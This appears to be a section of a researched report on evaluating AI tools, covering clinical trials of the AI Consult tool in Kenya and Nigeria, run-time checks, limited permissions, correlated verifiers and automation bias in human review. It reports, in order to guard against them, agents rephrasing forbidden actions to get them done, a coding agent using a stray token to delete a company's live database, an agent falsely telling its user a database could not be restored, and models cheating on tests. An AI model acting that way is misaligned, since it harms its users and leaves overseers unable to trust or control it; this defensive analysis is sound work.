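| Both clinics | 100 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 85 of 4,000 (2.1%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of the patients treated with it are at the clinic where treatment fails more often. The adjusted analysis in the Kenyan trial accounts for differences between clinics and between officers, so it is the better guide to the tool's effect.

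The estimates also favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker support than it seems. The trial recorded 196 failures, or about 12 per clinic, and the statistical model pulls uncertain estimates for single clinics towards the overall average, so these estimates tend to agree with one another.

The trial's best estimate is that the tool prevented five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, but the plausible range runs from 13 fewer failures to one more. The tool may therefore have a small benefit, but a large one is unlikely.

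An average this small can include patients who benefited a great deal. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, an officer named Njeri describes hearing a whoosh in an infant's chest. She credits AI Consult with helping her catch a heart defect she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. A single case can't show how often this happens, or how often an alert leads to a needless referral.

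The trial confirmed that officers write better notes with the tool. Doctors reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note were about 70% higher with the tool. But officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so a note could improve without any change in the patient's care.

Measures closer to the patient's treatment improved little. Officers with the tool were no better at using antibiotics correctly for fever, diagnosing high blood pressure or recognising malnutrition, although some of these patient groups were small. Spending on antibiotics did fall by $0.15 per patient, while the model cost $0.04 per patient. The researchers chose this comparison after the trial, and it leaves out costs such as training and software development.

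### What officers did with 1,000 red alerts

The expert panel also reviewed 1,000 cases in which AI Consult had raised a red alert. It judged the tool's advice and the officer's response separately:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Was the advice safe and appropriate? | Definitely 49.4%, mostly 42.4%, neutral 4.0%, somewhat unsafe or inappropriate 3.1%, unsafe and inappropriate 1.1% |
| Did the officer follow it? | Fully 19.5%, partly 57.3%, not at all 23.2% |
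| Was the officer's decision to follow it or not justified? | Yes 28.4%, no 71.6% |

The advice was good in nine cases out of ten, but the panel approved of the officer's response in fewer than three out of ten. Officers ignored the advice in 232 cases, so at least 484 of the 716 decisions the panel found unjustified came from officers who had followed it at least in part. An officer might, for example, have added a missing detail to the note but kept the wrong drug.

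The panel may have been too harsh, because officers do not write down everything they know about a patient or the clinic. The review also covered only alerts that appeared, so it does not show how often the tool gave a green tick to a dangerous plan, which may matter more for safety.

Agweyu and colleagues conclude that AI assistance was safe, but that the trial was too small to detect rare harm. There were 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. In the AI group, 14 patients were hospitalised or died, compared with 17 in the other group. These results make frequent serious harm unlikely but provide little evidence about a harm that affects one patient in 10,000.

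The trial was more independent than the first study. The Gates Foundation paid for it, and OpenAI had no role in its design or analysis. However, OpenAI had helped Penda develop the tool, and two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

### Doctors who saw the same patients

The Kenyan reviewers relied on records because nobody else had examined the patients. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) solved this problem in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a study of 660 visits to two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, between January and May 2025.

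Each patient first saw a community health worker, who examined them and wrote a care plan. A language model commented on the plan, and the worker wrote a revised version. The patient then saw a doctor, who examined them from scratch and provided the treatment. Later the doctor rated the health worker's two plans without being told which was written with the model's help. Many patients also had laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia.

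This design compares two plans for the same patient, so differences between patients cannot distort the result. The researchers could also test the model's advice without exposing anyone to it. But nobody carried out the health workers' plans, so the study cannot show how they would have affected the patients.

The health workers said that the model improved care in 95% of visits. They changed their prescriptions in 54% of visits and their diagnoses in 41%. The doctors saw little benefit. They found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the revisions lowered that share by only 0.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The share of plans that left out necessary medication fell by 2.5 points from 38%, but the number of tests that the doctors considered useless rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients.

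Three academic doctors, who had not met the patients, then reviewed the notes for 59 of them, with two reviewers for each patient. They were much more positive than the doctors who had examined the same patients:

| Ratings for the same 59 patients | Reviewers of the notes | Doctors who examined the patients |
|---|---|---|
| Original plans with an error | 63% | 93% |
| Change after the model's advice | 16 points lower | 4 points lower (not significant) |
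| Judged the revised plan less harmful | 38% | 34% |
| Judged the original plan less harmful | 13% | 41% |

Abaluck and colleagues picked these 59 patients because the treating doctor had rated the original plan as very harmful or had seen a big difference between the two plans, so the percentages do not describe patients in general. But they show that two groups of qualified doctors can reach different conclusions about the same advice.

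Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model recommended more care for them, and the reviewers thought this more valuable than the treating doctors did. The reviewers had more training and may have given more weight to future risks. The treating doctors had spoken to the patients and may have doubted that they would keep up the treatment. The study cannot establish which group was right.

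Agreement with the treating doctor is not a perfect standard either. Testing everyone with relevant symptoms found anaemia in about 11%, and the doctors had failed to order a test for most of those patients. The laboratory results, which are more objective, were mixed. The model's advice led health workers to drop 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. It also led them to add 27 anaemia tests, only one of which was positive. That is a lower rate than testing everyone with symptoms produced, so the model was poor at picking out the right patients.

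Users can misapply good advice. The model's advice was to make sure that the malaria test was positive before starting treatment, but the health worker removed the test from the plan and kept the malaria drug.

### Following good and bad advice

The model recommended about 3.8 changes to the health worker's plan per patient. Abaluck and colleagues, with help from GPT-5, sorted these by whether they would bring the plan closer to the doctor's. They found that 53% would have brought it closer, 35% would have moved it further away, and the effect of the rest was unclear.

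Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations. They followed 37% of those that moved the plan towards the doctor's and 34% of those that moved it away. They therefore barely distinguished useful advice from poor advice, although they had been trained to treat the model as fallible and to adopt only what they agreed with.

One possible explanation is that the model received poor information. Patients in the Oxford chatbot experiment left out important symptoms, and health workers can also leave them out of their notes. To test this, the researchers replaced the health worker's description of the patient with the doctor's and ran the model again. Its advice on laboratory tests improved, so better notes would help, but the model still made more than one recommendation per patient that moved the plan away from the doctor's.

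### Process and outcome

Both Penda studies found clear gains in *process measures* but no clear gain in *outcome measures*. Process measures describe how someone did the work, such as the quality of a clinical note, while outcome measures describe what happened to the people served, such as whether a patient recovered.

Both results can be right, because most mistakes in primary care do not make the treatment fail. Suppose that AI Consult prevents a treatment error in 7 of every 100 visits, as the first study implies, and that 1 in 20 of those errors would have led to failure. The tool would then prevent 3.5 failures per 1,000 patients, lowering the failure rate from 2% to 1.65%.

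A trial needs many patients to detect such a small change. *Statistical power* is the chance that a trial will detect an effect that exists. Agweyu and colleagues calculated that they needed about 9,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1%. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.65% would take roughly 70,000, by the standard formula and with their allowance for similarities between patients of the same officer. They report that detecting a modest difference in hospitalisations and deaths would take more than 100,000.

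The trial's result was imprecise mainly because the researchers had planned to detect only a very large effect. Few tools that comment on notes could be expected to halve treatment failure, especially at clinics that already audit their care regularly. The researchers partly blame a lower failure rate than expected, but the rate without the tool was 2.0%, the same as they had planned for.

Process measures, such as errors in notes, are attractive because the errors are common, so a much smaller study can detect a change. They are useful only if better scores lead to better results for patients. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) uses the term *proxy displacement* for treating a convenient measure as the real goal. It describes 28 cases from education, healthcare, software and law in which good test results did not carry over into practice. In one, a coding assistant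 did well on tests of whether its code worked, but about 40% of its solutions contained security weaknesses.

The cases show that the problem occurs in many fields, but not how common it is, because the paper's purpose was to illustrate failures. Some involve older prediction software rather than generative AI.

Mondal and Bhardwaj also propose a way to define what an evaluation should measure:

utility = capability after using the tool − capability before

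Capability here means a person's ability to reach their goal, and the result depends on what counts as "before". Comparing Penda's officers who have the tool with those who don't measures how much it helps while they use it. Comparing officers' unaided work at the start with their unaided work after a year of using the tool measures whether they have gained or lost skills. A tool could do well on the first comparison and badly on the second. Neither Penda study tested officers without the tool after they had become used to it, and 14 days of follow-up is too short to show slow effects on patients.

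Researchers can also use measures that fall between the note and the patient's recovery. In Nigeria, they used a second examination and laboratory tests. An office that uses AI to draft benefits letters could check how many stated the right amount and how many people had to write back. Such measures change more often than rare disasters occur, and a better-written record alone cannot improve them.

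### Old models in new trials

Both Penda studies used GPT-4o, which Penda chose partly because it answered quickly. The randomised trial appeared almost a year after its last patient enrolled, and by then much stronger models were available. The Nigerian study also collected its data in the first half of 2025. Agweyu and colleagues describe their result as a benchmark for its time and expect newer models to do better.

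How much better a stronger model would do probably depends on what limited the older tool. In Kenya, experts approved of 92% of the advice that came with red alerts, so a stronger model could improve that advice only a little. It might find more of the mistakes that GPT-4o missed, but officers would still have to act on its warnings. In Nigeria, more than a third of the recommendations moved plans away from the doctor's, so a stronger model could help more there, provided the doctor's plan was the better one.

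Penda can replace the model in AI Consult without rebuilding the tool, but it cannot run a trial with 70,000 patients each time. It could instead repeat the cheaper parts, such as the expert review of alerts. The Nigerian method would also work, since it needs only a few hundred patients and puts none of them at risk from the model's advice.

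## Which technical designs limit the harm an unpredictable component can do?

Health workers in the Nigerian trial followed good and bad advice from a model at almost the same rate, so an organisation cannot count on its staff to filter out a model's mistakes. The organisation can look for a model that makes fewer mistakes, or design the surrounding system so that each mistake does less damage.

### Safe AI or safe use of AI

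*Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) illustrates the choice with a car. If a system using radar and simple rules prevents collisions, AI can run the adaptive cruise control without anyone having to prove that the AI is safe. When the AI misjudges a gap, the rule-based system brakes, and the passengers feel a jolt but the car doesn't crash.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* that, to use a large model safely, engineers should treat it as an untrusted black box and check it from outside while it runs, because nobody knows exactly how it works. They also recommend several layers of defence, so that no single failure can cause an accident. In their view, training a model to behave well will always be imperfect, because a very large number of defects remain, each of them rare.

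Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, reach a similar conclusion from research on human error. They took the "dirty dozen", a list of twelve common causes of human error, and looked for a counterpart to each in an AI agent. Five of them are:

| Cause of human error | Counterpart in an agent |
|---|---|
| Fatigue | The task requires more context than the model can process |
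| Distraction | Something in the input leads the model to neglect its rules |
| Lack of knowledge | The model has outdated information or no access to the right reference |
| Lack of resources | The agent has no access to the tool it needs |
| Pressure | The agent puts speed before accuracy |

After a human error, managers can try to correct the person or change the system around them. With an AI agent, the first option mostly means retraining the model. Bellay and colleagues want organisations to focus more on the system, partly because an agent that rejects a forbidden action may later rephrase it and carry it out. A rule outside the model applies regardless of how the agent phrases the action.

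The comparison is only an analogy, and they did not test it. Rest helps a tired nurse and a shorter input helps an overloaded model, but in both cases someone other than the nurse or the model can fix the cause.

Bloomfield and Rushby are too pessimistic about training when they go further and call the alignment of opaque models intractable. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that newer models break fewer rules because of how developers trained them. In Vaid's experiments on copying, one model never cheated, while others usually did.

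Safeguards also have trouble catching wrong answers that look right. Software can recognise a command to delete a database, but not a wrong diagnosis in a fluent summary. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that it is hard even to specify a correct result when a general-purpose model does ordinary office work. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), AI judges that had not seen the source document reached a balanced accuracy of at most 0.587, where guessing would score 0.5. When given the document, every judge reached at least 0.775.

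Checking an AI's answer requires evidence beyond the answer, such as a source document, a database record or a test. If there is none and an expert would have to redo the work to check the answer, the organisation needs a better model or should not use AI for the task.

### Narrow tasks and fixed formats

Giving a model a narrow task prevents mistakes in work that nobody has tested it on. Requiring a fixed output format also lets software reject malformed answers. For example, a booking assistant that must choose from a list of free appointments cannot invent one. Unusual requests do not fit these limits, so staff have to handle them. An answer in the correct format can still be wrong, as when a model marks a dangerous treatment plan with a green tick.

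There is little evidence for this practice. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) gave an agent a set of five changes to make on a network with 25 sites. The agent succeeded in none of six attempts through the basic interface, but in all six through an interface with fixed data types and grouped changes. The two interfaces differed in several ways, so the experiment cannot show which feature helped. Across the study, better interfaces did not reduce the rate of damage to other parts of the network.

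Bellay and colleagues recommend also limiting what the model reads, for example by giving data-heavy subtasks to a separate agent. They base this advice on engineering judgement.

### Conventional code for calculations and rules

A model can draft a letter about housing benefit, but conventional code should calculate the amount. The code returns the same sum whenever the inputs are the same, and an auditor can read the formula. Somebody has to write and maintain the code, and it will still give a wrong result if the model passes it the wrong income. This recommendation again rests on engineering judgement, but researchers have measured the effect of putting rules into code.

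Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied failures on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The agent receives written instructions about which bookings it may cancel, but the cancellation tool accepts any properly formed request. In 78% of these failures, the database ended up wrong without any tool reporting an error.

The researchers added four rules in ordinary code. Before the agent changes a record, this code checks the request against the database and either allows it or returns a reason for refusing. With GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, the share of runs that succeeded rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. The share of tasks on which all five runs succeeded rose from 8% to 26%. A repeat with three times as many runs found nearly the same gain in average success. With the stronger GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers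 did not repeat that test.

They also checked whether each block was correct, meaning that the benchmark's reference solution avoided the same action:

| Rule | Requests blocked | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel only eligible bookings | 161 | 161 |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 |
| Apply the baggage allowance | 42 | 2 |
| Never change the number of passengers | 9 | 9 |

The baggage rule was nearly always wrong, so an organisation has to test its rules as well as its model. Code can only enforce rules that it can check against the data. It can check whether a ticket is refundable, but not whether a customer's reason for a late claim is convincing.

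The gain also depends on the tools, since similar rules brought no improvement on retail tasks, where the tools already refused forbidden requests. The researchers wrote the airline rules and tested them on the same set of tasks, and they did not check whether firmer instructions to the model would have worked just as well.

### Checks while the agent runs

Rules like these are one kind of *run-time check*, which examines each action before it takes effect. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote their rules in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. They proved that their software allows an action only if the rules permit it, although the proof cannot show that the rules themselves are right.

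In a test of five models on τ²-bench, agents carried out at least 33 forbidden actions without the check and none with it. Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the software only refused an action, and to 70.9% when it also explained which rule the agent had broken. The fall to 70.9% was small enough to be chance.

Success rose in the study by Reddy and colleagues but not in the one by Sankar and colleagues. One likely reason is that the forbidden actions in the Sankar study occurred in only about 2% of unguarded runs, so there was little to gain from stopping them.

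When no exact rule is available, another model can judge the action. This works in more situations, but the judge makes mistakes and takes time. *StepGuard* (2026) reports about 2.5 seconds of checking per task, or 7% of the total time. In *RAIL Guard* (2026), checking actions in advance and revising the agent's plan cut unsafe actions from 10.6% to 7.1%, without measurably reducing task completion.

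Blocking a bad action does not complete the task. In one of the airline tasks, the agent kept meeting the same refusal and failed all five times. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) cites a system that stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly.

### Adding a second check

Suppose a model makes an error in 5% of its answers. A check that catches 80% of errors lowers the rate to 1%, provided somebody corrects what it catches. A second check of the same quality lowers it to 0.2% if the two checks miss errors independently. If both miss the same errors, the rate stays at 1%.

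Most pairs of checks fall somewhere in between. By the same formula as for two workers' errors, the chance that both checks miss an error is 0.2² + r × 0.2 × 0.8, where r is the correlation between their misses:

| Correlation r | Errors that both checks miss | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 20% | 1% |

False alarms also add up. If 95 of every 100 answers are sound and each check wrongly rejects 5% of those, one check rejects an average of 4.75 sound answers and two independent checks reject 9.3. A second check can therefore nearly double the wasted work while adding little protection.

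Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculates how correlation between checks affects longer chains of them. In one example, the model is wrong half the time, each check misses 30% of errors, and the correlation is 0.3. Of the answers that pass five checks, 4.7% are wrong, about 20 times the 0.24% expected if the checks were independent. This is because the errors that get past the early checks are the most likely to get past the later ones.

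However many checks an organisation adds, the error rate cannot fall below the rate of errors that no check can recognise. If these made up a tenth of all errors in the first example, 0.5% of answers would stay wrong.

Han's figures come from theory and simulation, but real AI judges have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models provided about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to agree on a wrong answer less than once.

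Having several versions of a program vote on the output can reduce failures even when their failures are not fully independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which programmers separately wrote the same program, but used coding agents instead. It tested 48 versions on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Letting three versions vote still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

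Han concludes that organisations should use more varied checks rather than more checks. A housing office could compare the income in a draft letter with the tax record and recalculate the benefit in code. This would probably catch more errors than asking two more models whether the letter looks right.

### Limited permissions

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was working in a practice environment when a login detail did not match, according to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026). It then found an access token, which works like a password for software, in an unrelated file. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a single request to the cloud provider deleted the database and its backups. The outage lasted 30 hours.

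Replit had separated its practice and live databases after its own accident in 2025. PocketOS also had a practice environment, but the token let the agent bypass the separation. A token that worked only in the practice environment would have prevented the deletion, whatever the model did. Backups that the token could not delete would have limited the damage.

Restricting an agent's permissions can make it less useful, but the loss is small when the permissions match the job. Sankar and colleagues also ran a test in which agents could read data but not change it. The success rate of attacks that directly gave the agent harmful instructions fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely required changes, success on them stayed at about 75%, while the attack success rate fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

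Permissions do not prevent harm caused by what the agent writes. In customer service and travel, attacks aimed at the text of the reply succeeded in 30.2% of cases with the safeguards and 41.0% without them. Bellay and colleagues also warn that several permitted steps can together produce a forbidden result.

### Reversible actions and staged commits

A mistaken action does less harm if staff can undo it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies an agent's actions by how fully they can be undone. Reading a file changes nothing, and restoring the file's previous version completely undoes an edit. A payment to a fraudster may be impossible to recover.

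With a *staged commit*, the agent first makes its changes in a separate copy. Software then checks the changes together and applies either all of them or none. *Cordon* (2026) describes a design that also holds back outside effects, such as emails, until the check is complete. The design adds delay and engineering work. It also cannot recall an email once it is sent, so the organisation can only make up for a mistake afterwards, for instance with a correction or a refund.

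Undoing failed attempts seems to help agents that repair cloud services. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) reports that STRATUS, which returns the service to a safe state after a failed repair, succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents, though other parts of its design may have contributed. Trying again is useful only if the model can do better the next time. In *SREGym* (2026), STRATUS had the highest repair rate of all the agents when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but low success on the weaker Kimi K2.5.

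Agents also need a way to check whether an action has already happened. If a request succeeds but the confirmation is lost, an agent that tries again may charge a customer twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this fault. They completed 83.5% of tasks under normal conditions, but recovered from the fault in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise handle. Simple retrying duplicated an action in 53.3% of trials.

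A standard remedy is to attach a unique key to each request so that the receiving system can ignore repeats. On the three tasks where the system supported these keys, agents always recovered and never duplicated an action. The keys made no difference on six of the other nine tasks, which had no protection against repeats. The main experiment used two small models, but tests with newer commercial models also showed a gap between normal success and recovery.

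Many agents cannot undo their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found that rollback was the rarest of the capabilities it examined, especially for outside effects such as payments.

### Fixed versions and fallbacks

Fixing the model version prevents the supplier from replacing the model without warning. Before switching to a new version, the organisation can do *regression testing*, which means running the same cases through both versions and looking for answers that got worse. It should compare individual cases as well as averages.

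A test set of 180 cases has an 84% chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects 1 case in 100, but only a 16% chance for a fault that affects 1 in 1,000. The organisation also has to repeat the tests whenever the supplier retires a version.

The tests should cover the safeguards too. Reddy and colleagues chose their rules using the small model. When they applied those rules to GPT-5.2, three tasks in which the rules blocked something went worse than before. The general case for fixed versions and regression tests rests on engineering judgement, because failures that a test prevented are hard to measure.

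A *fallback* is what the system does when the model fails or *abstains* (declines to answer). Winther and Fredriksen describe a monitor that watches a machine and returns control to the older, conventional software before the machine reaches a dangerous state. The monitor has to act early enough, and the older software has to be able to bring the machine back to safety. If the monitor checks the AI's commands instead of their effects, it may discard a better command than the older software would have given.

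They wrote about physical machines, but a clinic could do something similar. If AI Consult stopped responding, the record could remove any earlier tick, show "no comment available" and bring up Penda's older decision trees. Penda would have to maintain the trees, and officers who had not used them for months might be slow with them.

Designers also have to decide what happens if a check breaks. Sankar and colleagues block the action, which is safer but can stop legitimate work. Reddy and colleagues let it through, which keeps the service running but without the protection of that check. Blocking makes sense for a payment, but a letter should still go out if the spelling check breaks.

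Deciding when the model should abstain is harder. Most agents' stated confidence barely distinguishes their successes from their failures, so missing data or a broken rule may be a better trigger for abstaining.

### Why autonomy raises the requirements

Suppose a council will accept one wrong payment per 1,000 applications. If a clerk reviews every draft and catches 90% of errors, the model can be wrong in up to 1% of cases. If the model pays without review, it can be wrong in only 0.1%. If it also has to carry out 20 steps, and a mistake in any of them makes the payment wrong, each step can fail only about once in 20,000 times.

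Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy. Programmers widely adopted coding assistants despite their flaws because a person remained involved in the work. For agents that act alone, the researchers suggest minimum scores for consistency and safety before an organisation moves from a pilot to live use, much as aircraft must pass certification. Pan and colleagues say that assessments of more autonomous systems must also cover their permissions, stored information and actions.

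*From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) describes an agent gaining autonomy in stages. It first only makes proposals, then acts with human approval at important points, and finally works alone within limited permissions. The order is sensible, but deciding when to move to the next stage is a matter of judgement. An organisation also needs to reassess the agent at each stage, because a good record of proposals does not show, for example, how the agent will recover when a payment confirmation is lost.

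### Interfaces for output that varies

Most software shows one answer, which hides that another run might have given a different one. In *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications*, Weisz, He and colleagues (2024) proposed that designers make this variation visible. An application can tell users that answers may vary, show several versions and highlight the differences. It can also mark uncertain passages and slow users down before an important decision.

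In the hospital study by Landon and colleagues, some models' answers split three to two when they were asked the same question five times. An interface could ask the model the question five times and show the doctor the split. This would take five times as much computing, and five matching answers could still be wrong. Showing several answers also takes up a doctor's time, so it suits a difficult decision about a blood thinner better than a routine prescription.

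Weisz and colleagues asked 18 people, mostly designers, to look for the principles in nine commercial products, and then had two product teams apply the principles. This tested whether designers found them clear and relevant, but did not measure whether users made better decisions, so the principles remain informed judgement.

Some users want one output that meets set criteria, while others want to explore possibilities. Someone looking for a slogan, for example, benefits from ten different suggestions. When users are exploring, an organisation should keep the variation, because somebody chooses among the outputs before any of them takes effect.

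## How well do human review and monitoring work?

Many organisations rely on a person to check a model's output before it takes effect. In the trials in Kenya and Nigeria, clinicians often ignored good advice or followed bad advice, so a human decision-maker will not necessarily catch mistakes. How well review works depends on the reviewer's working conditions, and organisations can use monitoring to measure how many errors still get through.

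### Why automation leaves people the hardest work

Engineers faced this problem in factories and power plants decades ago. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers who consider human operators unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operators to do the rest. The operators' job is then usually to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Operators lose the skills they need to take over from an automated system when they stop practising them, and they tend to have to take over when the process is behaving strangely. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone responding to a sudden alarm hasn't had that preparation. Bainbridge also noted a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on operators who had learned by running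 them manually, and that later generations would not have this experience.

People find it hard to keep watching a display on which little happens. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on one for more than about half an hour. Some managers made operators keep a log so that they would pay attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

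*Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch et al., 2024) applies the argument to language models. People who use these models spend less time producing work and more time evaluating it, often without the understanding they would have gained by doing it themselves. One programmer in a study the paper reviews could not immediately see an error in generated code, and felt the code would have been easier to understand if they had written it. Others handled large numbers of suggestions by scanning for expected keywords.

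Automation can also make the remaining work more tiring. The National Academies' workshop proceedings, *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), describe a call centre that automated its easy calls. Its staff then handled only difficult calls all day, and their stress and anxiety increased.

Much of Simkute and colleagues' evidence comes from early programming tools, which made more mistakes than current ones. But fewer mistakes do not necessarily make review more effective. Suppose a model makes an error in 5% of letters and a reviewer catches 80% of them, so 1% of letters go out with an error. A better model makes an error in only 2% of letters, but the reviewer now rarely finds anything, reads less carefully and catches only 40%. The share sent out with an error rises to 1.2%.

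### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer first needs enough time. Suppose a doctor takes five minutes to write a reply to a patient and three minutes to check an AI draft properly. If one draft in five is so poor that the doctor has to start again, the average time with AI is 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 4 minutes, which saves a minute per message. If half the drafts are that poor, the average is 5.5 minutes, and the doctor can save time only by checking less carefully.

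Researchers who compared AI drafts with real replies to patients concluded that doctors may spend longer editing drafts than writing their own replies, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 professionals at a health system in New York City used only 19.4% of AI drafts. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so it gave staff more to read.

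A reviewer, like an automated check, needs information that does not come from the model, such as a tax record. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society warns in *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use* that people tend to start from the AI's recommendation and then look for evidence for or against it. Their judgement is therefore not independent, even if they later consult other sources.

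An agent's report on its own work is not independent evidence either, and it may be wrong or incomplete. Replit's agent, for example, told its user that he could not restore the deleted database, although he could. A reviewer should compare such a report with the files, the test results and the record of the agent's actions.

Skilled reviewers are less easily misled by wrong AI suggestions, but they still make more mistakes when they see them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy was 79.7% when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong, while very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.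 The suggestions did not come from a language model, so the figures may not apply to people reviewing a language model's output.

A reviewer must also have the authority and the means to refuse. At the National Academies workshop, the engineer Missy Cummings described people who could oversee self-driving cars but could not intervene to prevent a crash. In an office, a target of 100 letters a day may be the obstacle, because sending any back makes the target harder to meet. Reviewers also need some freedom to depart from routine, and *The ironies of human factors* (2025) calls such human variability an indispensable asset.

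Finally, errors have to be frequent enough to keep the reviewer's attention. Someone who checks 50 letters a day will see an error every other day if the error rate is 1%, but only once in 20 working days if it is 0.1%. An organisation could plant a few known errors, count how many the reviewer catches, and use software to stop any the reviewer misses. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing the number of failures because operators would stop trusting the system. Staff should therefore know that some errors are planted.

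### Experiments with wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of it in Pakistan in mid-2025. The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions with deliberate errors in three cases.

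The doctors who received error-free suggestions scored an average of 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the others. About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong suggestion, because half of the second group's suggestions were sound. If the two groups did equally well on cases with sound suggestions, the second group's first choice was right in only about 62% of the cases with faulty ones. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether the doctors would have done better alone. It also does not show how much the training helped, because everybody had received it.

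A simulation of office work had even worse results. In the study, summarised in epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI drafts of replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained errors, and for each of those four, 13 to 15 doctors failed to make adequate corrections. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. The study did not measure how many errors doctors make when they write their own replies.

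Review worked better in an experiment reported in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries answered 16 questions each. For each one, they recorded their own answer, saw an AI tool's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and then gave a final answer.

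Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. With the tool, doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones, out of 736. They were not simply deferring to it, because they kept their own correct answer in 31 of the 48 cases in which the tool was wrong. But their behaviour depended on whether they thought that a source supported the tool's answer:

| | A source seemed to support the tool | No source seemed to support it |
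|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong at first, tool right: doctor switched to the right answer | 77% | 34% |
| Doctor right at first, tool wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 35% | 92% |

Sources therefore helped doctors reject unsupported answers, but made them more likely to accept a wrong answer when a source appeared to support it. The second row covers only 48 decisions. The researchers also did not assign supporting sources at random, so some wrong answers may have been convincing for other reasons.

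### Which remedies help?

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning system in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Unlike in the earlier trial, both groups received the errors, and one group also received two kinds of warning. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The second was an accuracy rating for each case, averaged across three models from different families and shown as a number and a traffic light.

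Doctors who received the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial cannot show which of the two warnings helped. It may also overstate how well the traffic light would work in practice, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves and there was no particular reason to expect the three rating models to make the same ones. When errors arise naturally, models often make the same mistakes, so the light could be green for a wrong answer.

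A simpler remedy is to ask reviewers for their own judgement before they see the tool's answer. The doctors in the dermatology experiment worked in this order and improved, but no group saw the tool's answer first. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a trial by Everett and colleagues that tried both orders. Whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, doctors diagnosed better with it than with conventional resources, though doctors and AI together did not automatically beat the AI alone. The order may therefore matter less than the argument about independence suggests, at least for accuracy on test cases.

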